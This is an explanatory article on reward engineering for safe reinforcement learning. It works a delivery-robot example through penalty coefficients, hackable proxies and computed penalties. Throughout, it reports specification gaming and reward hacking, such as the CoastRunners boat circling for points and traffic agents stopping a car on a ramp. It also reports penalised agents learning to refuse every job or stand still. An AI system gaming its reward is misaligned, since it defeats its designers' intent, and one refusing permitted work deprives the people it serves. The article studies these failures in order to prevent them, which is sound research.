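# Reward engineering for safety in reinforcement learning, and whether preference-based objectives replace hand-written penalties

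## Rewards, penalties and two kinds of preference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score. Engineers have used it to control robots, play Go and train language models. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that people usually write by hand. Reward engineering means adjusting that rule until the trained program behaves as intended. Where safety matters, designers usually add penalties, which take points away for harmful behaviour. Anticipating every harm and deciding how many points to deduct for each is hard, so some researchers propose building the objective from preferences instead.

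### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. For example, the agent might control a robot that carries parcels across a shop. The state of the environment at each step includes where the robot is, whether it still holds the parcel, and whether the glass shelf along the way is intact. OpenAI's introductory guide, *Part 1*, defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. A robot with a camera gets only observations. The robot then takes an action, such as moving one square forward. In the standard formal model, a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so anything that matters later, such as the condition of the shelf, has to be part of the state.

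The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A policy can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or it can give each action a probability. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's parameters. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

After each step the reward function gives the agent a number, which may depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. The total along a trajectory is the return. Many algorithms count later rewards for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

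return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that an agent with a discount factor (γ) near 1 is far-sighted, while one with a factor near 0 goes for immediate reward. For example, a reward of 20 ten steps away counts for about 18 when γ = 0.99, but only about 7 when γ = 0.9. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end. For a short task with a clear end, designers can leave out discounting and add up the rewards.

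The same policy can produce many different trajectories, because both the policy and the environment may involve chance. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. This sum, called the expected return, is an average over all the trajectories the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. A consequence left out of the reward function has no weight in that average, however much the designer cares about it.

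In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) observes that a person most often programs the reward signal explicitly, and warns that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if someone must first write a reward function for each new environment. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use language models to write rewards, includes a run that shows how much the details of the code matter. A language model wrote eight reward functions for one simple job, pressing a button in a robot simulator. Each function was then used to train a policy for a million steps with the same learning algorithm. The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

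### Penalty terms

A policy can also score well while doing harm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot meant to scratch a patient's itch. The robot did well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The usual repair is a penalty term, a negative amount that the designer adds to the reward to discourage some behaviour. In its simplest form:

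r = r_task − c × (violation)

Here r_task is the reward for the task. The violation equals 1 at each step where the unwanted event happens and 0 otherwise, though designers sometimes use a measured quantity instead, such as the force above a threshold. The penalty coefficient c sets how heavily the violation weighs against the rest of the reward, so it has to be on the same scale as the task reward.

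With several hazards, the designer subtracts a term for each, with its own coefficient, so the reward becomes a weighted sum. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that most reward functions written as Python code have this form, and that later rounds of revision mainly tune the coefficients and seldom change the structure. The paper suggests that this is why extra rounds bring less and less improvement. Human designers also propose a reward, train a policy, look at what it does, revise the reward and repeat, a routine researchers jokingly call "graduate student descent".

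A penalty alone cannot teach an agent to complete a task. Suppose the parcel robot lost points for broken glass and earned nothing for deliveries. Standing still would then score as well as any other behaviour, so the robot would have no incentive to learn to deliver. *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties on the path an agent takes towards a checkable result, tested this case. Training with a penalty and no reward for the outcome drove task success to zero on every random seed (each repeat of the experiment). The runs without a penalty kept making progress.

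### A delivery robot with two routes

In a worked example, the parcel robot earns 20 points for a completed delivery and loses 1 point per step, which stands for time and battery charge. It can take a 6-step route past the glass shelf, where it breaks the shelf 10% of the time, or a 10-step route around the shelf, where it breaks nothing. If it breaks the shelf, it loses c points but still completes the delivery. There is no discounting.

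| Route | Steps | Chance of a breakage | Return if nothing breaks | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 10% | 20 − 6 = 14 | 14 − 0.1c |
| Long | 10 | 0% | 20 − 10 = 10 | 10 |

The entry for the short route is an average of two outcomes. Nine times in ten the robot collects 14 points, and once in ten it collects 14 − c, so the expected return is 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × (14 − c) = 14 − 0.1c. The designer's views about broken glass can affect this calculation only through c.

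It is common to give a reward at the goal and a small penalty at each step. In *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024) illustrate reward design with a grid world that gives +10 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. They also describe potential-based reward shaping, which is easy to mistake for a penalty. The designer gives every state a potential Φ, such as the negative of its distance from the goal, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. This guides the agent along the way and speeds up learning without changing the best policy.

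In the delivery example without discounting, the added amounts cancel along the route until only Φ(end) − Φ(start) remains. Both routes start and end in the same places, so a potential based on distance adds the same total to each and cannot change their order. A penalty for breakages, however, lowers the expected return of the short route only. Designers add it so that it can change which route is best.

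A designer who tested the robot in an empty room might never have thought of glass. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) address this problem in *Inverse Reward Design*. People write a reward with certain training scenarios in mind, but the same reward can lead to unwanted behaviour when the agent meets a new scenario, such as a different kind of terrain. The paper proposes that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it based on the scenarios the designer had in mind.

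### The term "reward engineering"

Daniel Dewey popularised the term in a 2014 paper on the reward engineering principle, the idea that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing their rewards becomes both more important and harder. Arbital's *Reward engineering*, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, takes the phrase from Dewey and uses it for a style of research that replaces an objective that is hard to optimise with a convenient proxy produced by machine learning. One of the post's proposals is to train a learner to predict human judgements and use the predictions in place of the expensive real ones.

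Christiano later posed the problem more sharply, asking how an evaluator that is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions should score the agent's behaviour so that the agent's best strategy is to make good decisions too. Being smarter may not be enough. If the task is to draw an original picture and the agent adapts an existing one, the agent only needed to look at that picture, but the evaluator may have to consider every existing picture to find the source.

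The term "reward engineering" is now mostly used in a narrower, more practical sense. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as creating the reward function, although they also use the term for a wider set of techniques, including algorithms that design the function. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for programming work, deals largely with how to combine several reward components. It recommends that researchers report how sensitive their results are to the components' weights, and that they treat correctness as a constraint, so that a program that fails its checks cannot compensate with reward from other components.

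In Christiano's broad sense, reward engineering includes learning an objective from human judgements, so such learning can hardly replace it. The idea of a replacement makes sense only in the narrow sense, where people choose reward terms and coefficients by hand and keep adjusting them.

### Two meanings of "preference-based"

There is a second ambiguity, and it causes more trouble. Researchers use the word "preference" for two different things, and readers often confuse them.

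One kind of preference is a comparison, in which a person, or a model standing in for a person, judges one behaviour better than another. For the delivery robot, the judge might watch recordings of a six-step run past the shelf and a ten-step run around it, then pick the better one. A learning algorithm fits a reward model to many such choices, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which links the chance of preferring one behaviour to the difference in total reward. The agent then maximises the learned reward as it would a hand-written one. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and is well known from the training of chat assistants. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classes it as a form of preference fine-tuning. Some other forms skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons.

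The other kind of preference is a preference distribution, which requires no comparisons. It is a probability distribution over states or observations that specifies how often the agent should want each to occur. A designer might give "parcel delivered, shelf intact" a high probability and "shelf broken" a very low one. The agent then looks for actions whose predicted outcomes match the distribution. This usage belongs to active inference, a framework with roots in theoretical neuroscience, in which the agent also acts to reduce its own uncertainty.

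Both kinds of preference use probabilities, which adds to the confusion. In learning from comparisons, a probability is how likely a judge is to choose run A over run B, while in a preference distribution it is how often the designer would like the agent to encounter an outcome. For example, a judge who always picks the run with the intact shelf has not specified how often a breakage would be tolerable.

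Active inference and reward models learned from human feedback came from different research communities, and general surveys still treat them separately. Murphy covers active inference in the chapter on policy-based methods, under reinforcement learning as inference, and these reward models three chapters later, among methods for language models. Surveys also treat safety constraints separately. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, groups safe reinforcement learning with multi-agent and hierarchical methods and leaves RLHF for the next part.

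Evidence about one sense of "preference" does not carry over to the other. The success of chat assistants is evidence that people can usefully compare pieces of text, but not that an engineer can write down a sensible distribution over the things that may happen to a robot in a shop. With comparisons, an algorithm has to infer from people's choices how bad a breakage at the glass shelf would be. With a preference distribution, somebody has to state this or find data from which to learn it.

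Either approach would spare the designer from picking c. Two approaches that don't use preferences would do the same. The designer could calculate c from facts about the task, or replace it with a constrained objective, which sets an explicit limit on how often breakages may happen. In every case, people still have to supply the facts, the limit, the judgements or the probabilities, and check that the trained robot does what they meant. The specification burden is everything people must state, label, tune or check before the objective captures what they want. Removing c from the reward function may not reduce this burden, since the same work may return in another form.

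## Why safety is hard to write as a penalty

Researchers disagree about what should replace hand-written penalties, but they largely agree on how such penalties fail. A designer can overlook a hazard, measure the wrong quantity, set a coefficient too low or too high, or write terms that interfere with one another. Distinguishing these errors is useful because fixing one often does nothing for the others. For example, a better coefficient for broken glass does not protect a vase that has no term in the reward.

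### Hazards nobody listed

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and listing every such hazard may not be feasible. The reward gives no weight to omitted hazards, so the robot may cause major damage to gain even a tiny advantage on the task.

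The delivery robot behaves this way when c = 0. The short route then earns 14 points and the long one 10, so the robot risks hitting the shelf on every trip to save four steps, and would do so even to save one.

For some tasks, the reward has to cover many considerations. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a reward for a self-driving car may have to cover progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. If the designer rewards progress but leaves out the passengers' experience, the car may learn to accelerate harshly.

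The designer could instead penalise all change to the environment, which avoids listing hazards but requires a definition of change. Amodei and colleagues considered this and found new problems. If the penalty grows with the difference between the present and starting states, the agent has a reason to resist every change, including changes that other people make. The designer could compare the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot already holding a heavy box. The amount of change measured may also depend on how the designer represents the state, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

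### Measurements that come apart from the goal

A reward can include a term for the right concern and still measure it badly, because designers often use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure than what they care about. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

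The fault lay in the score, so a better learning algorithm would not have fixed it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents make such faults worse in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They used four simulations: traffic control, the response to COVID, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies alongside the "true" rewards, trained agents on the proxies, and scored them on the true rewards, varying the size of the neural network. In five of the nine cases, the proxy led to a policy with low true reward. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

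In one traffic simulation, the true objective included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway moved faster and the average speed rose, even though the stopped car made no progress.

Four of the nine proxies covered the right concerns but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these led to low true reward. Another four left out a concern or measured it differently, and three of those led to low true reward. Nine hand-built cases are too few to conclude that wrong weights are less harmful than the other errors. In Riverraid, a proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement looked harmless as the networks grew, but longer training on it lowered the true reward. Most of the proxies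 correlated strongly with the true reward, so a high correlation is weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

More recent benchmarks have the same weakness. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors rated videos of simulated humanoids that had learned to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both scored about as well.

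Harm can also be hard to see. In the same study, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores for simple manipulation, but only 0.36 for care tasks. This was partly because success in care tasks depends on contact force, which is hard to judge from a video.

### The size of the coefficient

Suppose the designer has thought of the glass shelf and can detect every breakage. The designer must still choose the penalty, c. The long route earns 10 and the short route earns 14 − 0.1c on average, so the long route is better only when c exceeds 40. At c = 20, the short route still earns 12, so the best policy is to take it and break the shelf on one trip in ten. The best policy doesn't change until c passes 40, so a designer who raises c gradually gets no warning of how close the threshold is.

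In general, the safe route wins when

c > (extra cost of the safe route) ÷ (chance of harm on the risky route)

In the original shop, the threshold is 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40. Both 4 and 0.1 depend on the floor plan and on how the robot moves, not on the glass, so the threshold changes with them.

| Setting | Short route | Long route | Long route wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shop | 14 − 0.1c | 10 | c > 40 |
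| Breakage chance falls to 5% | 14 − 0.05c | 10 | c > 80 |
| Long route grows to 14 steps | 14 − 0.1c | 6 | c > 80 |
| Both changes | 14 − 0.05c | 6 | c > 160 |

If a designer settled on c = 50 in the original shop, the robot would avoid the shelf there but risk breaking it in the other three settings. Taking the short route where breakages are rarer would be reasonable if a broken shelf were as bad as 50 extra steps. But if the designer found 50 by raising c until the robot behaved well, then 50 is just a value above that shop's threshold and doesn't measure how bad a broken shelf is.

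Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of the reward functions in detail. For nine of these, they could estimate the returns for a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash the higher return. A lecture by Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, shows how easily this can happen. If a car gains 1 point for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 point for crashing, it ends with 3 points, while a parked car ends with 0.

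Even when a reward ranks these outcomes correctly, a policy that takes far too much risk can score well. In another of Knox's examples, a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes on one drive in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Driving scores higher than staying parked until the chance of a crash reaches one in six.

Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the nine driving rewards and converted it to kilometres per collision. Even the strictest reward allowed 2,000 times as many collisions per kilometre as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply, but the gap is too wide for that to explain the pattern.

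Designers have a reason to keep penalties low, because a high penalty can make refusing to work the robot's best option. Suppose the long route also carries a 1% chance of a breakage, and the robot can decline a job for 0 points. With a breakage penalty of c, the long route earns 10 − 0.01c on average. It beats the short route once c exceeds about 44, but above 1,000 the robot does best to refuse every delivery. The upper limit is a more serious problem early in training, when the robot often breaks things on any route. A penalty that would still let a skilled robot make deliveries may teach an untrained one to stand still, which prevents it from improving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a good policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

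The same freezing can happen when training uses an explicit limit on violations. In an experiment in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), the agent became more cautious as the limit got stricter, and at the strictest setting it learned not to move.

Large coefficients also make learning noisier. On the short route, the return from one trip has a standard deviation of 0.3c, which is 12 points when c = 40 and 300 points when c = 1,000. Saving a step earns only 1 point, so random breakages can make it hard for the robot to learn to move efficiently. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning under safety constraints, explains why designers use large coefficients anyway. With a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess over a limit, the penalised problem generally matches the constrained one exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity.

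### Terms that interact

When a reward has several terms, a designer can change the effect of one coefficient by changing another term. The delivery robot's step cost already covers battery charge. Suppose a colleague adds a separate battery penalty of half a point per step. The short route now earns 11 − 0.1c and the long route earns 5, so the robot takes the long route only if c is above 60, where the threshold used to be 40. A robot with c = 50, which used to go around the shelf, now takes the short route past it.

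Knox and colleagues warn about this kind of double counting in driving, where separate penalties for collisions and repair costs both count damage to the car. Terms can also conflict without overlapping. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, identifies combining conflicting objectives as a central difficulty, and adds that driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road. Small penalties can also add up. In *RLNVR* (2025), several mild penalties on a language model's text together outweighed the reward, and the model learned to echo its prompt.

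A simple safety task can involve many reward terms. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm to reach a goal without hitting pillars, using a reward with eight terms, including distance to the goal, progress, nearness to obstacles, height, collisions and time. In preliminary runs, where a collision ended the episode, the policy collapsed to a collision rate of 100% without the term for nearness to obstacles. A plausible reason is that the arm lost points for distance and time at every step, and crashing ended these losses. In the final design, the arm can pass through a pillar but is penalized for each step inside it.

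### How people choose the numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. They then watched 30 people with training in the field, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small grid world. The grid has food in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The goal is to keep the agent from being hungry for as many steps as possible. The reward function is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

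Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with only 47% when the food and water were in opposite corners. As with the longer detour in the delivery example, reward values that work over one distance can fail over another. Booth and colleagues see these results as support for the proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

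Most participants made the mistake of rating how good each situation was and using the ratings as rewards, without adding up what the agent would collect over time. One person gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, since that seemed better than being thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever.

Trial and error also ties a reward to the algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for this grid world and ranked them by how well the agents did. When they changed only the discount factor, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. The study used a single toy task and one-hour sessions. Engineers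 on real projects have more time, but they have to choose far more than four numbers.

In a harder case, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips, saw which landing an expert preferred in each pair, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. After every change they could see the return their weights gave to each clip. Six of them also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert's choices overall. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this measure.

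Participants without the score adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. Those with the score made 44 adjustments, and their agents succeeded in 63% of attempts. The groups had only five and six people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Participants also could not train an agent during the session, although they would in normal work. Still, the group without the score could see the expert's choices and mostly failed to turn them into good weights.

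### When a partial reward is safe to optimise

Every list of penalties is incomplete, so it matters whether an incomplete reward can ever be safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the question a precise form in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Let J_true(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the reward the designer really wants, and J_proxy(π) its expected return under the reward the designer wrote. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

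J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

Switching from π′ to π raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the true one.

Some incomplete rewards pass this test. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each room equally. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. But a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

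These robots only choose which rooms to clean, but other agents can also choose their actions at random, with any probabilities. For such agents, Skalse and colleagues proved that an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same return, unless the true reward itself gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. One can therefore picture each policy as a point in space and each reward function as a direction in which return increases. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change of policy raises return under one and lowers it under the other. Such changes are also possible among policies that are close to the best, so considering only those policies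 does not rule out hacking.

The delivery robot shows how strict this is. Suppose the true penalty for a breakage is 60 points, the designer writes c = 50, and the robot can again decline a job for 0 points. The long route never breaks anything and earns 10 under both rewards. The short route earns 9 under the written reward and 8 under the true one, so both rewards rank the long route first. A robot that takes the long route 85% of the time and otherwise declines the job earns 8.5 under either reward. The written reward ranks the short route above this mixture and the true reward ranks it below, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Yet a robot that fully optimised the written reward would take the long route, as the designer wants.

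Skalse and colleagues stated that if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, there is always a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions to require that the points representing the policies do not all lie on one line. The delivery robot's two fixed routes show why this is needed. When the true reward favours one route, any proxy that distinguishes between the routes either agrees with the true reward or reverses its ranking.

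For hand-written penalties, the theorem means that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable when judged against everything people care about. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to restrict the available policies, limit how hard the agent optimises, or use methods that don't maximise a reward. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because a reward counts as hackable if it ranks any pair of policies in the wrong order, however unlikely training is to reach them. A hackable reward may not lead to hacking in practice.

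*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if optimising it gives a lower true return than the reference policy does. Mistakenly writing 50 for 60 is harmless by this definition, because the best policy under the written reward is also the best under the true one.

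Both definitions apply regardless of who or what wrote the reward. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards learned from human judgements almost certainly hackable too. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

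## The case for keeping penalties and calculating their size

A designer could acknowledge every failure described so far and still keep a single reward with penalties. If the problem is that people guess the penalty c, the designer could calculate it instead. The agent would then need no second signal and no new learning algorithm. This works only if a reward can express what the designer wants and the designer can find a large enough penalty.

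### The reward hypothesis

The case starts from reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If so, designers can specify safety by choosing the right reward values, without a special kind of objective.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. Four of their five conditions are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

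- Completeness: the preferences rank every pair of lotteries, though they may rank them as equal.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble containing A is better than the same gamble with B in its place.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history. The fifth allows a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. Under it, what has just happened can weaken the preference between two possible futures but not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when some Markov reward, with a discount factor that can vary from step to step, represents them.

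Some sensible goals fail the fifth condition. Suppose the delivery robot passes through two aisles, and the shop wants it to keep to the same side in both so that customers can predict its path. Left-left and right-right should each earn more than left-right or right-left. A separate reward for each side of each aisle cannot produce this ranking. The two matching runs together collect the same four rewards as the two mixed runs, so they cannot both be worth more. Bowling and colleagues also cite Abel and colleagues (2021), who gave examples of policy rankings that no Markov reward can express.

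Adding memory to the state solves this problem. If the state records which side the robot took in the first aisle, a Markov reward can be higher when it takes the same side in the second. Jiang, Mai and colleagues apply the same method to safety by adding the cost so far to the state, so that a penalty can apply only to runs that exceed the allowed total. Many objections about what rewards can express can therefore be met by adding information to the state, which makes learning harder but keeps the single reward.

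The continuity assumption is harder to avoid. A shop owner may hold that no saving of time justifies any added risk to a child. This owner has no break-even probability, so no finite penalty can represent the preference in every environment. In a particular environment, however, a finite penalty can produce the same behaviour as an absolute ban.

### A penalty that outweighs any gain

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate such a penalty for deterministic environments. The engineer marks certain states as safety violations. Other states are irrecoverable, meaning that a violation will follow whatever the agent does, as when a car is moving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. The engineer doesn't have to identify the irrecoverable states, but Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation follows within H steps of entering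 one.

They then change the environment so that an agent that reaches a violation stays there forever and receives −C at every step. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the calculation compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one:

- After an unsafe action, the agent collects at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever. With discounting, this comes to [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] ÷ (1 − γ).
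- After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever, so it can collect at least r_min ÷ (1 − γ).

The safe action is always better if the second amount exceeds the first, which happens when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives these values:

| Steps to a violation (H) | γ^H | C must exceed, per step | Total discounted penalty at the violation |
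|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 151 | about 15,100 |

For comparison, an agent that earned the maximum reward at every step forever would collect 100. The penalty is modest when danger appears quickly, but when danger takes hundreds of steps to arrive, discounting shrinks the penalty's present value so much that the designer has to set an enormous one.

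Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) reach a similar result in *Safe Value Functions*. In a deterministic system where failure, once unavoidable, occurs within a bounded time, some finite penalty is always enough to make the best policy avoid failure whenever it can. Any larger penalty also works, and the policy still performs the task as well as any safe policy could. The sufficient penalty again grows exponentially with the time to failure, relative to how far ahead the agent looks. Massiani and colleagues add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, but that designers should stay near it because very large penalties can impair exploration. Their guarantee applies only when failure is banned completely. If the designer would accept a small risk, there may be no penalty whose best policies all respect the limit, which is one reason to prefer explicit limits.

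Thomas and colleagues built their formula into a learning algorithm that updates C from the rewards it has seen. The agent learns a model of its environment and practises on ten-step runs simulated with that model. They tested it on four simulated robots. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth had to keep its head off the ground. The algorithm earned at least as much reward as several established safe-learning methods, with a fraction of the violations. Those methods did not plan with a learned model, so some of the advantage may come from planning. But the same algorithm also had more violations with C = 0, which is evidence that the penalty itself helped.

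The experiment also shows how much tuning researchers could avoid by using a formula. Thomas and colleagues tried values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for a parameter of one competing method. The best value was 1,000 for two of the robots and 1 for the other two.

The formula does not apply to the delivery robot, because its breakages happen by chance. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to chance violations, without experiments. They call an action unsafe if it leads to a violation with probability at least p even when the agent chooses well afterwards, and they assume that a violation follows such an action within H steps with probability at least q. Their condition on C divides by qγ^H − p. They note that under these definitions q can be no larger than p, so the divisor is negative and no penalty satisfies the condition. The argument works only where the risks of safe and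 unsafe actions are clearly separated, so that q can exceed p.

### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) accounts for chance from the start. It studies tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, and defines a safe policy as one that makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. Its penalty depends on two properties of the environment, diameter and controllability. The diameter is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, over all starting states and policies. Controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect the chance of a safe ending, from 0 when they make no difference to 1 when they fully decide the outcome.

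The paper introduces the problem with a chain of four states: a start, a trap one step away, a middle state, and a goal just beyond the middle. Each step gives a reward of −1. If actions always work, the agent reaches the goal with a return of −2. If entering the trap also gives −1, the best policy is to enter it and end the task there, since −1 is the higher return. The reward at the trap must be below −2 to prevent this.

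The general formula, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues call the Minmax penalty, is

min{ r_min, (r_min − r_max) × diameter ÷ controllability }

In the chain, r_min is −1, r_max is 0, the diameter is 2 and controllability is 1, so the formula correctly gives −2. If actions fail a quarter of the time, the agent reaches the middle state 75% of the time when it aims for that state and 25% of the time when it aims for the trap. Controllability therefore drops to 0.5, and the formula gives −4. However, comparing the two policies' returns directly shows that any penalty below about −2.3 would be enough.

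The paper's theorem states that any reward at the unsafe states below the Minmax penalty makes every optimal policy safe, and any reward above it makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task. The second claim is false. Suppose the goal is one step from the start and the trap is two steps away, with the same rewards and no failures. The formula still gives a penalty of −2. But with the ordinary −1 at the trap, the agent gets a total of −1 for going to the goal and −2 for going to the trap, so it goes to the goal. When the safe route is also the quickest, the agent needs no extra penalty. The Minmax penalty is large enough to cover unfavourable tasks, and many tasks need a much smaller one.

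In a later poster, also titled *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that guarantees safe policies regardless of the task rewards. They replace the earlier exact value with lower and upper bounds, and state that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known or expected.

The formula's penalty can be much larger than necessary. Suppose a breakage on the sixth step of the delivery robot's short route ends the trip without a delivery. The short route is then worth 12.1 points minus a tenth of the penalty, so any penalty above 21 makes the robot take the long route. The diameter is 10, controllability is only 0.1, and rewards range from −1 to 19 (the 20 points for delivery minus the last step), so the formula gives a penalty of 2,000. If the long route also carried a 1% risk, a penalty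 of that size would make the robot refuse every job, as in the earlier example, and refusing would be the safe policy by the paper's definition.

#### Learning the penalty

Measuring the diameter and controllability would require testing every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues calculate the penalty from the agent's value estimates instead. Most reinforcement learning agents estimate the value of each state, which is the return they expect from there. The algorithm tracks the lowest and highest values seen so far. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the normal reward with the lowest value minus the highest, so nobody has to tune a coefficient.

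The shortcut treats controllability as 1, which is correct only when outcomes don't depend on chance. In the delivery example, an agent with accurate values would set a penalty of 20, just short of the 21 it needs. If the short route broke the shelf only 5% of the time, the agent would need a penalty above 61, but the rule would still give 20. Errors in the value estimates during training can push the penalty higher, and the rule never lowers it, so the agent may end up safe anyway. Nangue Tasse and colleagues rely on a related effect, in which the penalty grows as accidents make the estimates worse.

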